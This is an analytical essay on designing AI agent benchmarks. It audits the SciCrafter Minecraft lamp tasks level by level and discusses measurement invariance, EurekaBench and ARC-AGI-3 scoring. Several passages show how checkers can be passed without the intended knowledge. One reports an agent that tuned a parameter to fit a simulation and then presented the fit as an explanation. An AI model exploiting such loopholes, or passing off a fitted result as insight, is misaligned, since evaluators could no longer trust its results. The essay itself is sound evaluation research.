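The order in which an agent can discover the rules is looser. The agent must look at the stored times before it can notice that some are wrong or missing, so *clock* and *chat* both depend on *copy*. *Reset* depends on *clock*. Nothing connects *chat* with the camera. These dependencies leave seven possible knowledge states out of 16.

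| Rules the agent holds | Rules within reach | Levels it passes if it makes no errors |
|---|---|---|
| none | copy | none |
| copy | clock, chat | 1 |
| copy, chat | clock | 1 |
| copy, clock | reset, chat | 1, 2 |
| copy, clock, chat | reset | 1, 2 |
| copy, clock, reset | chat | 1, 2, 3 |
| all four | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The levels form a perfect Guttman scale even though the rules themselves have no single order. An agent that finds *chat* early gets no credit for it until it has found everything else. The order of the levels is therefore no evidence that agents must discover the rules in that order. To test that, the designer would need a separate small task for each rule. If an agent passed the tasks for *copy* and *chat* but failed those for *clock* and *reset*, it would show that agents need not discover the rules in that order, even though the order of the levels would stay the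 same.

A pass at a level above a failed one would refute the claimed order of the levels. If P is a pass and F is a failure, the patterns that fit the order, from Level 1 to Level 4, are FFFF, PFFF, PPFF, PPPF and PPPP. The other eleven possible patterns count against it. An agent with the pattern PPFP, for example, failed Level 3, supposedly because it lacked *reset*, but passed Level 4, which supposedly requires *reset* too. Perhaps the sets of pictures in Level 4 can be dated without it.

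The agent may also have failed Level 3 through a careless error. Falmagne and colleagues give every problem a probability of careless error and a probability of a lucky guess. If an agent knows all four rules and slips on each level 10% of the time, it produces PPFP in 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7%, of runs. One such run is weak evidence against the proposed order of levels, but five or more in eight runs would happen only about once in 10,000 times if the slips are independent. If Level 3 is so laborious that the agent slips there 60% of the time, however, PPFP appears in 44% of runs and is unsurprising. Choosing the slip rate after seeing the results can make almost any order fit them, so the designer needs to estimate the rate separately.

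The agent's knowledge also has to stay the same from level to level. An agent that takes the levels in sequence may fail Level 3, learn about the reset from the failure, and then pass Level 4. SciCrafter's main results come from runs that carry experience forward in this way, so an agent that fails one level and passes a higher one in those runs would not by itself refute the order.

Average scores cannot settle the matter either. Suppose that agents pass the four levels 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. These averages could occur if every run fits the scale, but also if success on each level is independent of success on the others, in which case 39% of runs would contain a pass above a failure. Distinguishing the two cases requires the results of individual runs.

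## The Minecraft lamp tasks, level by level

SciCrafter is a good place to test the second premise because Zhou and colleagues name the knowledge its levels are supposed to require and publish the numbers that are supposed to make it necessary. Minecraft's wiring rules are also simple enough that a reader can work out on paper whether a device would light its lamps. Based on the published numbers, one step between levels clearly requires a new rule, while most of the others require only more lamps.

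### How the wiring works

Minecraft's world is made of cubes called blocks, and its wire is redstone dust, a powder that the player lays on top of them. The signal fades along the dust as in the earlier lamp puzzles. The first piece usually has a strength of 15, according to the Minecraft Wiki, so the fifteenth has a strength of 1 and the sixteenth has none. A lamp is equally bright at any strength above zero, according to the wiki article *Redstone mechanics*, so a player can't tell from the lamps that the signal is about to run out. In one of the faulty devices that Zhou and colleagues built to illustrate typical mistakes, a single zigzag of 94 pieces of dust lights only 10 of 32 lamps. The benchmark's project page, *SciCrafter*, associates this mistake with smaller models such as Qwen3-32B.

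Dust also has a direction. A straight line of it points along its length, so a lamp beside the line stays dark. In another of the faulty devices, seven parallel wires all carry power but light only 14 of 32 lamps, because the rest stand between the wires. Dust turns towards a lamp beside it in the game's Bedrock Edition but not in the Java Edition. Zhou and colleagues expect language models to recall the game's details badly, partly because of differences like this.

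Solid blocks such as stone can carry power too. A button powers the block it sits on, and that block powers the dust around it. Dust also powers the block underneath it, but only weakly, so that block can light a lamp touching it but can't power other dust. Glass carries no power. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the central stone of a working 32-lamp device with glass, every lamp stayed dark.

A repeater restores a signal only from its back to its front, so four repeaters placed backwards are enough to leave 24 of the 32 lamps dark. According to *Redstone Repeater*, a repeater also delays the signal by 2, 4, 6 or 8 game ticks, depending on its setting. Dust adds no delay. A game tick is a twentieth of a second, but players often count in "redstone ticks" of two game ticks each, which makes the four possible delays 1, 2, 3 and 4.

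### Five families of tasks

The agent starts each task in an empty cube, 21 blocks along each side. It has an unlimited supply of dust, repeaters, redstone torches, stone and glass, and it must place one button and a set number of lamps. The checker then presses the button and records the state of every lamp at every game tick. Nothing may stand directly on top of a lamp, so the agent can't light lamps by laying dust over them.

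SciCrafter has five families of tasks, and each has five levels with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 lamps.

| Family | Task | What else changes from level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Light all lamps at the same time | Nothing |
| B | The same, with a main wire that splits into branches | Longest wire path: 8, 12, 15, 18, 20 blocks |
| C | Light the lamps one after another, with delays of 1, 2, 1 and so on | The sequence gets longer |
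| D | Light lamps at distances of 4, 8, 12 and 16 blocks at the same time | Nothing |
| E | Keep all lamps lit for a set time | The time: 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 ticks |

### The published gaps for Family A

Zhou and colleagues publish a level-by-level list of the missing knowledge for Family A alone.

At level 1, with four lamps, the agent has to learn that the button needs a solid block to sit on, that dust does not conduct diagonally, and that a lamp needs powered dust next to it. If the agent leaves out the block under the button, the circuit looks right but doesn't work.

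Level 2 requires a hub that feeds smaller hubs, so that the signal reaches lamps diagonal to the centre. The agent must also keep the layout symmetrical.

At level 3, the agent must learn that signals fade. Zhou and colleagues imagine 16 lamps in roughly two rings, with the outer ring close enough to receive a signal.

The difficulty in Level 4 is crowded wiring. Redstone dust connects to any dust beside it, so two wires laid next to each other become one. To power 32 lamps, the agent has to run many branches off shared main wires and keep the branches apart.

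Level 5 introduces repeaters. The agent must learn where to put them, which way they face and how much delay they add. A lamp behind one repeater lights at least two game ticks later than a lamp behind none, but the checker allows a difference of only one tick, so the agent must place repeaters symmetrically.

Two entries in this list are doubtful. The first places fading signals at 16 lamps, but the body of the same paper places them between 32 and 64. The second is that lamps need powered dust next to them. According to the Minecraft Wiki's entry on lamps and an article on the official Minecraft website, a lamp also lights when it touches a powered block. This offers a way around most of the list.

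### Sixty-four lamps without a repeater

Zhou and colleagues do not test whether an agent could pass a level without the knowledge they assign to it. The audit below is new and uses only the constraints they printed. They printed complete task files only for level 1 of Families A to D, so at higher levels their checker may enforce further conditions that would change the results.

The button sits on top of a block of stone. Four rows of stone run outwards from underneath this block in the shape of a plus sign, and dust covers the rows. The first piece of dust in each row touches the central block and receives a signal strength of 15. Each piece of dust then powers the stone below it. The lamps sit on both sides of the stone rows, at the same height as the stone, with air above them.

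An arm *k* blocks long has 2*k* places for lamps along its sides. Four arms would have 8*k*, but two arms share the place at each of the four inner corners, so the plan has 8*k* − 4 places.

| Level | Lamps | Shortest arms that suffice | Places for lamps | Weakest signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 block | 4 | 15 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 blocks | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 blocks | 20 | 13 |
| 4 | 32 | 5 blocks | 36 | 11 |
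| 5 | 64 | 9 blocks | 68 | 7 |

At level 5, the device uses 36 pieces of dust and no repeaters, while the working 32-lamp device that Zhou and colleagues print uses 112 pieces. The build region has room for arms of ten blocks, which would give 76 places. Since dust adds no delay and lamps light instantly, all the lamps come on together. All of this follows from the wiki's rules, and the printed constraints don't forbid it.

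An agent that finds this plan at level 1 can pass the other four levels by making the arms longer. It never needs a hub, and its signal never comes close to running out, so for that agent every level of Family A after the first is size scaling.

An agent that doesn't know that powered blocks light lamps has to point dust at each lamp. The 15-block limit still leaves a lot of room, since 381 of the 441 cells in a single layer of the build region lie within 15 steps of the centre. That count alone doesn't show how many lamps fit, because wires take up space and merge when they touch, but a layout with 64 lamps exists.

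One wire runs across the middle of the layer, through the button's block. Five more wires cross it at right angles, one through the middle and the others five and ten blocks away on either side. At every second block along these five, a single piece of dust branches off and points at a lamp. The middle one of the five feeds 20 lamps. The two wires at five blocks feed 36, counting one lamp at each end. The outer two have the edge of the region on one side and feed 8 more, the last of them from the fifteenth piece of dust. This agent has to plan around the fading signal, so the rule that Zhou and colleagues assign to level 3 matters to it at level 5, but it still doesn't need repeaters.

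Both layouts fit within three of the region's 21 layers. The level is still hard, and no agent that Zhou and colleagues tested lit 64 lamps in any family. Some of those agents received a hint for this level that mentions repeaters, which may have led them away from simpler designs. If the checker enforces only what Zhou and colleagues printed, failing at 64 lamps does not show that an agent did not know the rule about repeaters.

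### A real threshold in Family B

Family B increases the length of the wire as well as the number of lamps. The longest path grows from 15 blocks at level 3 to 18 at level 4, which is too far for the signal to travel unaided. The agent can extend the signal's range slightly by ending the wire in a block of stone. Fifteen pieces of dust power the stone in the sixteenth place, and the stone lights a lamp in the seventeenth, but a lamp in the eighteenth stays dark. The step from 15 to 18 therefore crosses a mechanism threshold even for an agent that knows this trick.

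The agent could restore the signal with two torches instead of a repeater, unless the checker forbids it. Zhou and colleagues mark levels 4 and 5 "repeaters required", which may describe a condition in the checker or only what they expect. Either way, the step from level 3 to level 4 is knowledge-gap scaling under the corrected definition, because the rules that were enough at level 3 are no longer enough at level 4.

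The other steps in Family B require no new knowledge. Redstone dust alone can carry the signal 8, 12 or 15 blocks. A single repeater extends it by another 15 blocks, to a total of about 30, so an agent that can manage 18 blocks can also manage 20. The agent can also put the repeater before the first branch, which gives every lamp the same delay and leaves no delays to balance.

Level 3 is exactly at the limit, so an error of one block matters. Zhou and colleagues include a sample of recorded knowledge in the paper's appendix to show the format, and it lists the first piece of dust as having a strength of 14. An agent that believed this would expect the fifteenth piece to be unpowered and would add an unnecessary repeater.

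One reason to doubt Family B is that the agent chooses where the lamps go. The level 1 file lists two checks, that all the lamps light and that they light together. If the level 4 checker does not also measure the path, an agent can avoid the threshold by placing every lamp near the button.

### Distances and delays that stay the same

In Family D, the agent has to light near and far lamps at the same time. A signal to a distant lamp needs a repeater, which delays it, so the agent has to delay the signals to the nearer lamps by the same amount. This knowledge is subtle, but the distances are 4, 8, 12 and 16 blocks at every level, so an agent that has learned to compensate at level 1 has nothing more to learn about this by level 5.

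Level 1 may not require compensation, because 16 blocks is only just beyond the limit and can be counted in different ways. If the lamp stands in the sixteenth place, 15 pieces of dust fit in front of it and the last one lights it. If 16 blocks must lie between the button's block and the lamp, the agent can fill the sixteenth place with stone. In both cases, plain dust lights the near and far lamps at the same moment. The agent needs a repeater only if all 16 blocks have to be dust. The instructions say that the solution must compensate with repeaters, but neither of the two listed checks would catch an agent that ignored this.

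Family C requires lamps that light one after another. The delays alternate between 1 and 2 ticks, and the checker allows an error of one tick in each. Any delay from 0 to 2 therefore counts as 1, and any delay from 1 to 3 counts as 2. An agent can use a delay of 1 throughout and pass every level without reproducing the pattern.

A chain of repeaters left at their initial setting does this. At level 5, the last lamp should light 94 ticks after the first, but in this chain it lights after 63. The chain still passes because the checker compares each lamp only with the one before it, so it doesn't count the accumulated error.

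This result depends on what Zhou and colleagues mean by a tick. A repeater at its initial setting takes one redstone tick, which equals two game ticks, and both 1 and 2 fall within both ranges. The chain therefore passes as long as the delays and the tolerance are in the same unit, as they are in the printed formula. But the paper also gives repeaters delays of 1 to 4 ticks, which are redstone ticks, and equates the tolerance with 50 milliseconds, which is one game tick. If the checker mixes these units, the two delays become 2 and 4 game ticks, each give or take one. The only uniform delay that would satisfy both is 3 game ticks, but repeaters can produce only even numbers, so the agent would have to reproduce the pattern.

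Even so, both delays already occur among the first four lamps. The later levels repeat them in sequences of 7, 15, 31 and 63 gaps, so an agent that can build the first three gaps knows enough to build the rest. Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest model in the tests, still did worst on Family C when it worked through the levels in order without help, so a family can evidently be hard without requiring a series of discoveries.

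### A duration that may get easier

In Family E, the agent must keep the lamps lit for 4 ticks at level 1 and 12 ticks at level 5. Zhou and colleagues call this pulse extension, but the button already produces a long pulse. In their sample notes, they estimate that it lasts about 10 to 15 redstone ticks, and 10 is the usual figure for a stone button. A lamp takes another two redstone ticks to go out after losing power, so a lamp wired directly to the button would stay lit for about 12 redstone ticks, which is how long level 5 requires.

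If the durations are in redstone ticks, the agent needs a circuit that shortens the pulse at levels 1 to 4 but not at level 5. The plus-shaped device for Family A would also pass level 5. The agent has to build more at each level, but it needs less knowledge at level 5 than at the level before.

If the 12 ticks in level 5 are game ticks, the level would be demanding again, since that is only half as long as the lamps would naturally stay lit. But Family E also requires every lamp to light within one tick of the press. If that is a game tick too, every level of the family looks impossible, because a signal needs at least two game ticks to get through a repeater or torch, and dust alone cannot shorten a pulse. Agents did pass some of the lower levels, so the checker probably counts in redstone ticks here or applies a condition that Zhou and colleagues did not report.

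A checker that counted in redstone ticks everywhere would also be more lenient in Families A, B and D. The tolerance would cover the delay of one repeater, so one path could have one more repeater than another, but not two. The symmetrical placement that Zhou and colleagues list as part of the level 5 gap would matter much less.

### More lamps at every step

Five families with five levels each have twenty steps between neighbouring levels in total. Going by the printed numbers, only the step from level 3 to level 4 in Family B clearly adds a required rule. That step also doubles the number of lamps from 16 to 32, as the step to level 4 does in every family.

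If an agent passes level 3 of Family B and fails level 4, it may not have discovered how to restore a signal, or it may have restored the signal and then misplaced one of the many extra wires. The published levels always introduce the extra lamps and the extra distance together, so two more tasks would help distinguish these cases, one with 32 lamps at 15 blocks and the other with 16 lamps at 18 blocks. An agent that passes the first and fails the second can handle the extra lamps but not the extra distance.

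Zhou and colleagues let users configure their own difficulty settings, so these tasks don't require a new benchmark. Adding lamps is a poor way to introduce a rule about distance, because an agent can usually fit more lamps into the same space.

### Building a level that needs its rule

A designer can avoid most of these problems by calculating the threshold before choosing the levels. With plain dust, the farthest lamp that lights is 17 steps from the button's block, even with the stone trick. A level meant to require a repeater should fix the button and the lamps in place, with at least 18 steps between them.

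Moving the lamps can make a task require more rules, even with only four lamps. If the button is at the centre of a layer and the lamps are at the middle of its four edges, each lamp is ten steps away and plain dust reaches it. Moving the lamps to the four corners puts them 20 steps away, so the agent has to restore the signal. If one lamp is then moved to within two steps of the button, the three corner lamps light at least two game ticks later than the near one. With a tolerance of one game tick, the agent also has to account for this delay.

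The designer should also look for solutions that avoid the rule. A practical way is to remove the relevant parts from the supply and pay a skilled player, or use a search program, to try to pass the level without them. If someone can still light 64 lamps without repeaters or torches, the level does not require a restored signal. A failed search is weaker evidence that the level does require one, since another player may find a better solution, but the plus-shaped device is simple enough that such a search would probably have found it.

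A checker that accepts errors of up to *e* in either direction can distinguish two delays only if they differ by more than 2*e*. With a tolerance of one tick, the accepted range for a delay of 1 (0 to 2) overlaps with the range for a delay of 2 (1 to 3) but not with the range for a delay of 4 (3 to 5). A repeater can produce delays of both 1 and 4, so Family C could test its pattern just by replacing each 2 with a 4. The task file should also specify which kind of tick it uses.

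## Keeping the test the same at every level

The third premise is that the task's form and the checker can stay the same while the levels require new knowledge. SciCrafter is a good test of this too, because Zhou and colleagues define its tasks formally and publish the settings for each level.

### The parts of a lamp task

Zhou and colleagues write a task as *m* = (*I*, *s*₀, *u*, φ), where *I* is the instruction the agent reads, *s*₀ is the world at the start, *u* is the stimulus and φ is the checker. The agent builds until it decides it has finished. An evaluation program then applies the stimulus and gives the checker a record of the lamps at every tick. The agent succeeds if φ equals 1, regardless of its notes and reasoning.

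| Part of the test | Same at every level | Differs between levels |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Layout of the task file | Number of lamps, target values, some of the wording |
| Starting world | Empty cube, 21 blocks along each side | Nothing |
| Stimulus | One press of the button | Nothing |
| Checker | Kind of condition within a family, tolerance of one tick | Number of lamps, target values |
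| Supplies | Allowed types of block | Nothing |
| Interface | Commands to read and place blocks, list recent events, scan the wiring and press the button | Nothing |
| Budget | 50 verification trials per task | Nothing |

In a verification trial, the agent presses the button once and observes what the device does. In the tests with a helper agent, the helper's trials counted towards the same 50.

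In Family A, where all the lamps must light together, the condition is

|*tᵢ* − *tⱼ*| ≤ 1 for every pair of lamps *i* and *j*,

where *tᵢ* is the first tick at which lamp *i* is on. Four lamps that light at ticks 6, 6, 7 and 7 pass. If the last one lights at tick 8, the device fails, because 8 − 6 = 2. The inequality is the same for 64 lamps as for four, and the program simply compares more pairs.

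### Advantages of a fixed checker

A designer can create a level with 48 lamps just by changing a number, without writing a model solution or a new grading rubric. A program can generate as many levels as the designer wants. Pass rates are also easier to compare, because a device must meet the same kind of condition to pass at every level.

The agent never sees the verdict during its trials. It receives only the raw changes, such as which lamp came on at which tick, and has to judge whether the device works. This rules out the kind of guessing that would work on the holiday photographs. The goal is still clear, because the task file states the condition and the tolerance. An agent that reads its evidence correctly can work out the verdict if it knows which kind of tick the file refers to.

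But the task file for four lamps in Family A mentions "strong powering via a support block", which is part of the knowledge that the agent is supposed to discover at this level. The phrase is also almost word for word the hint that Zhou and colleagues gave at this level in separate tests. If the files for later levels reveal less, some of the drop after level 1 could come from the instructions. The phrase apparently helped much less than the hint, though. When Gemini-3-Pro attempted this level without experience from other tasks, it passed two of eight runs without the hint and all eight with it.

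A fixed checker also misses the same errors at every level. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined the tests for 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In one task, the agent has to upload a list of users. Six tests check things like whether the script runs and writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. In 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could alter the source data and still pass.

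### Same marks, different abilities

Even a checker without blind spots may measure different abilities at different levels. Psychologists study this problem as a question of measurement invariance. A test is invariant if people who are equal in the ability it is supposed to measure have the same chance of each score, whatever group they belong to. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of an intelligence test, explains that a test should show differences between people only if they differ in the attribute it measures.

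Suppose two pupils are equally good at subtraction, but one has just started to learn English. Both can answer "12 − 5". The next question is "Mia bought a dozen eggs and dropped five on the way home. How many are left?" The answer is still 7 and the teacher marks it the same way, but the pupil who is learning English may fail because of the word "dozen", so this question measures reading as well as subtraction.

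Schools face a similar problem with vertical scaling, which puts the results of tests for different grades on one scale. The usual method assumes that the tests measure the same trait at different levels of difficulty (Kroopnick, 2010, *Exploring Unidimensional Proficiency Classification Accuracy from Multidimensional Data*). But the trait may change from one grade to the next, which *Using a Projection IRT Method for Vertical Scaling* (Strachan, Cho and colleagues, 2021) calls construct shift. Almost all pupils also master the simplest skills as they move up, so tests of those skills stop separating strong pupils from weak ones.

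Knowledge-gap scaling deliberately changes what an agent has to know. The ability to find a missing rule should matter in the same way at every level, and the other demands should stay about the same, so that the scores measure discovery. In SciCrafter, the other demands grow. Suppose two agents each find the necessary rules 80% of the time at every level. One never makes a building error, while the other has a 98% chance of wiring each lamp correctly, independently of the other lamps.

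| Lamps | Careful agent | Slightly careless agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 64 | 80% | 22% | 58 points |

The agents are equally good at discovery throughout, so the growing difference between them comes entirely from execution.

Zhou and colleagues' results are compatible with this. With both hints and the helper agent, Gemini-3-Pro passed 92.5% of runs at level 1, 55% at level 4 and none at level 5. They think the remaining failures involve spatial reasoning, writing code and keeping track of long tasks. Fitting 64 lamps and their wires into a small cube is a layout problem even for an agent that knows all the rules. But the agent may not have found every rule, even with hints and a helper, so we can't tell from these numbers alone how much of the decline comes from layout.

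Departures from invariance can also be small. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects and marks every question the same way. They estimated the difficulty of its 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 models. Questions in science, technology and mathematics were harder when they contained more names of people, places and the like, but this made no difference in the other subjects. Still, the models' abilities in the two groups had a correlation of 0.965, so a model that was strong in one was usually strong in the other. The difference matters more to someone choosing a model for scientific work, because picking the top 50 models by overall score would leave out about 22% of the top 50 by science score.

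SciCrafter's 25 tasks are too few for the same analysis to be precise. *Position* (2025) also warns that a benchmark may not measure the same thing in different models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data.

### When 50 trials are not the same budget

The same number of trials can also be a tighter limit at some levels than at others. Zhou and colleagues tell the helper agent to repeat each experiment three times. Suppose finding a rule takes two experiments, one with the suspected cause and one without it. A level with one unknown rule then uses six trials and leaves 44 for testing the device. Five unknown rules use 30 trials and leave 20, and eight use 48 and leave two. An agent that is equally good at finding each rule could still fail the level with eight because it runs out of trials before it can correct its wiring.

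The trial budget is less restrictive for an agent that takes the levels in order and keeps its notes, since it has to find each rule only once. A good experimenter can also save trials by testing several things at once. For example, one press can send a signal down wires of ten different lengths, which shows roughly how far the signal travels. Agents that plan this way do better under a trial budget, and such planning is arguably part of being good at discovery.

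A larger budget at the higher levels could keep the number of trials per unknown rule constant, but it would give an agent that already knew some of the rules extra chances to debug its device. Recording when each run first produced a working device and reporting the pass rate after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 trials would be more informative. If the pass rate at the higher levels is still rising at 50 trials, the budget is probably limiting the agent's performance.

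### Harder surroundings, same objective

*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks harder while keeping the objective, the underlying facts and the scoring the same. It starts with 294 tasks from three benchmarks, which cover office workflows, work with files and command-line jobs. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then alters each environment in up to ten rounds, each building on the last. After each change, a program checks that an agent can still recover the necessary information with its available tools.

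In one task, the agent compares a company's customer, bank and invoice records and reports any discrepancies. At first, it can read the records directly from three files. After the first round, it has to look up links and prepare an export before it can open the records. The second round adds archives and an index that the agent must rebuild, and the third adds constraints on how the data are encoded. The agent still has to write the same report.

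Six models made one attempt at each version of every task, with a limit of 50 turns per attempt. On Claw-Eval-Live, the office benchmark, their success rates fell by 57 to 77 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 went from 86.7% to 28.6%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the 77-point drop, which is partly a result of the method, because the rounds of changes stopped once this model had failed an environment three times. The other five models' drops of 57 to 71 points are a fairer measure of how much harder the tasks became. Success rates fell by 42 to 47 points on the command-line tasks and 12 to 19 on the file tasks.

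Most of the added difficulty seems to come from the amount of work required. The agent's knowledge gap hardly grows, because the instructions describe the new steps for reaching the information and so give it the main new rules before it starts. On the office tasks, DeepSeek's average rose from 3.6 turns to 48.9, just under the limit, and from 8 tool calls to 237. In the task with the company's records, it went from 3 tool calls to 171 and ran out of turns while still collecting the records. Its score on that task fell from 0.98 to zero.

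Jing and colleagues also removed the dependencies between steps from 15 of the altered tasks. DeepSeek then passed all 15, having passed none before, and its average fell from 50 turns to 19. This confirms that the dependencies made the tasks hard, but removing them spared the agent both the extra steps and the need to understand how the steps fit together. Giving agents 500 turns on the unchanged versions would better separate these two sources of difficulty. If most of them then passed, the difficulty would have come mainly from the extra steps.

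A designer can therefore satisfy the third premise almost perfectly and still produce size scaling. Keeping the objective and checker fixed rules out some other explanations for a falling score, but it is not evidence that the harder levels require new knowledge.

### Research without a single checker

Lamp tasks have a result that a program can recognise. In open research, a theory can predict well without explaining much, and scientists may not know in advance what a good explanation would reveal. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to score research of this kind. Scientists helped choose its 26 partly solved problems from six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. An agent starts with puzzling observations and has four hours to run experiments, mostly in simulations. It then submits a proposed mechanism, both as a written explanation and as a program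 that makes predictions.

The benchmark scores the mechanism in several ways. Two AI judges check whether it contradicts basic assumptions of the field. The mechanism's program makes predictions about data the agent has not seen. The judges also decide how many of 306 questions about scientific insights the mechanisms can answer, such as why Antarctic ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched.

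| October 2026 | Accuracy of predictions | Insight questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 48.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |

A benchmark that checked only predictions would have ranked all three almost equally. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same problem and found that, excluding ties, the agent with better predictions had the lower insight score about 40% of the time. On a problem about how worms search for food, one agent adjusted the strength of a nerve connection until the simulation matched the target, then presented the fit as an explanation.

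The comparison with humans isn't entirely even. The human reference is the progress scientists have already made on these problems, and the experts drew many of the questions from the same research. An agent gets no credit for finding something the experts didn't foresee. On the other hand, Geng and colleagues suspect that the judges are sometimes too generous.

The insight score also depends on what the judges are allowed to do. In the main test, they could run further experiments to see what followed from a mechanism. When they could credit only insights that the agent had stated and tested itself, Fable's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Part of the higher score may therefore reflect the judges' skill at working out a mechanism's consequences.

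SciCrafter can specify exactly what the lamps must do without revealing how signals fade. Insight questions are harder to write without giving away part of the discovery, because a question about why ice behaves differently under compression reveals where to look. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable the questions in advance, insights contributed 32.5 points more to its overall score on a neuroscience problem and 15.8 points more on one about a fusion reactor. Each new problem also needs its own questions, about twelve on average, and experts have to write or check them, so nobody can produce a harder level just by changing a number.

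## Carrying discoveries from one level to the next

An agent often brings notes and ideas from earlier levels, so a late level also tests what the agent has kept. The fourth premise, however, compares an agent's success on one level with its success on the next as if the levels were separate tests. This carryover matters most in the ARC Prize Foundation's games, where an agent must finish each level to reach the next.

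### How the games build up

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they assume only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The player gets no instructions, not even on what the keys do.

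An invented game shows how levels can build on each other. On level 1, the keys move a blue square, and the level ends when the square reaches a blue ring. On level 2 the ring is red, so the player must first turn the square red by moving it across a red patch. Level 3 adds a yellow patch and a yellow wall that only a yellow square can cross. The player has to turn the square yellow, cross the wall, and turn the square red again before going to the ring. A player who crossed the red patch on level 2 by accident and didn't notice the colour change would pass that level but get stuck on level 3.

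The real games have at least six levels. The first is easy on purpose, so that the player can learn the basic kind of move.

### Checking that luck is not enough

The Foundation's studio tests every game with a program that plays at random for up to a million steps and must not beat any level after the first. Another program maps the situations a player can reach and estimates how often random play would win, which must be no more than once in 10,000 tries. In one game, ls20, random play has a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of winning the first level. The Foundation accepts this because it allows random play to win first levels occasionally.

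Ten members of the public then try the game, and at least two must finish every level on their first encounter with it. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. When many testers got stuck in the same place, the developers watched recordings of their play and revised the game. This testing is a good safeguard against obscurity because it shows that people can find the rules by playing. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

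Random play is a weaker test of whether a level requires a particular rule, because an agent can lack the rule and still search cleverly. StochasticGoose, the winner of a preview contest in the summer of 2025, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, mostly by searching. Random play also doesn't show whether a late level depends on the earlier ones. To test that, the studio could start some new players on level 4. If they finished it as quickly as players who had completed levels 1 to 3, the level would not depend on earlier lessons.

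### How the score works

The benchmark's score is called relative human action efficiency. For each level, it compares the number of actions the agent took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The baseline is the upper median among the testers who finished the level, such as the third best of five. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes. The score for a finished level is

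*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game with *n* levels is

*E* = min( *C*, (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*Sₙ*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) ),

where *C* is the share of levels completed, weighted in the same way. The final result is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has two levels, with human baselines of 10 and 30 actions, and level 2 counts double. An agent that needs 10 actions on level 1 and 60 on level 2 scores 1 on the first and (30/60)² = 0.25 on the second, so its result is (1 + 2 × 0.25)/3 = 50%. An agent that is slow on level 1 instead, taking 20 actions and then 30, gets (0.25 + 2 × 1)/3 = 75%.

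The cap *C* matters when an agent is fast but doesn't finish. Suppose it completes level 1 in 5 actions and never completes level 2. Its efficiency of 2 counts as 1.15, and squaring that gives 1.32, for a game score of 44% without the cap. But the agent has completed only a third of the levels by weight, so *C* limits its score to 33%. The Foundation's explanation differs slightly from its formula, since it limits the level's score to 1.15 after squaring, but the result here is 33% either way.

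A score of 100% is well above ordinary human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of the human tests that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

To save money, the Foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most (1/5)² = 4%. That is true for the level where the agent is stopped, but the agent also loses every level after it. For example, an agent might take six times the baseline on level 2 of a five-level game while working out a difficult rule, and then be able to match the baseline on levels 3 to 5. It would score 87% if it could continue, but only 7% with the limit.

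### From under 1% to solved

The highest score at the launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. The table gives the main results since then. Those up to September come from the games the Foundation keeps for testing commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's own harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
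| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A provider adapter is a harness that uses the model company's own way of preserving the model's earlier work. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures are the Foundation's results of 4 December, as reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by mid-November. It was the first model to do so.

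The best systems now solve ARC-AGI-3, and the September model used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

Smaller systems are not far behind. Tufa Labs won the Foundation's competition, where programs have to run offline, with a score of 72.56%. No one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The Foundation is preparing a fourth benchmark for early 2027 that is supposed to require new ideas, not just the use of known ones.

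### What the agent remembers between moves

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher on the same games with the adapter than without it. OpenAI had explained most of the reason in July, after its researchers wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored so badly on puzzle games.

They found two causes in the Foundation's harness. The model reasons in private before each move, and the harness deleted this reasoning after the move. At the next move, the model could see its past actions and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

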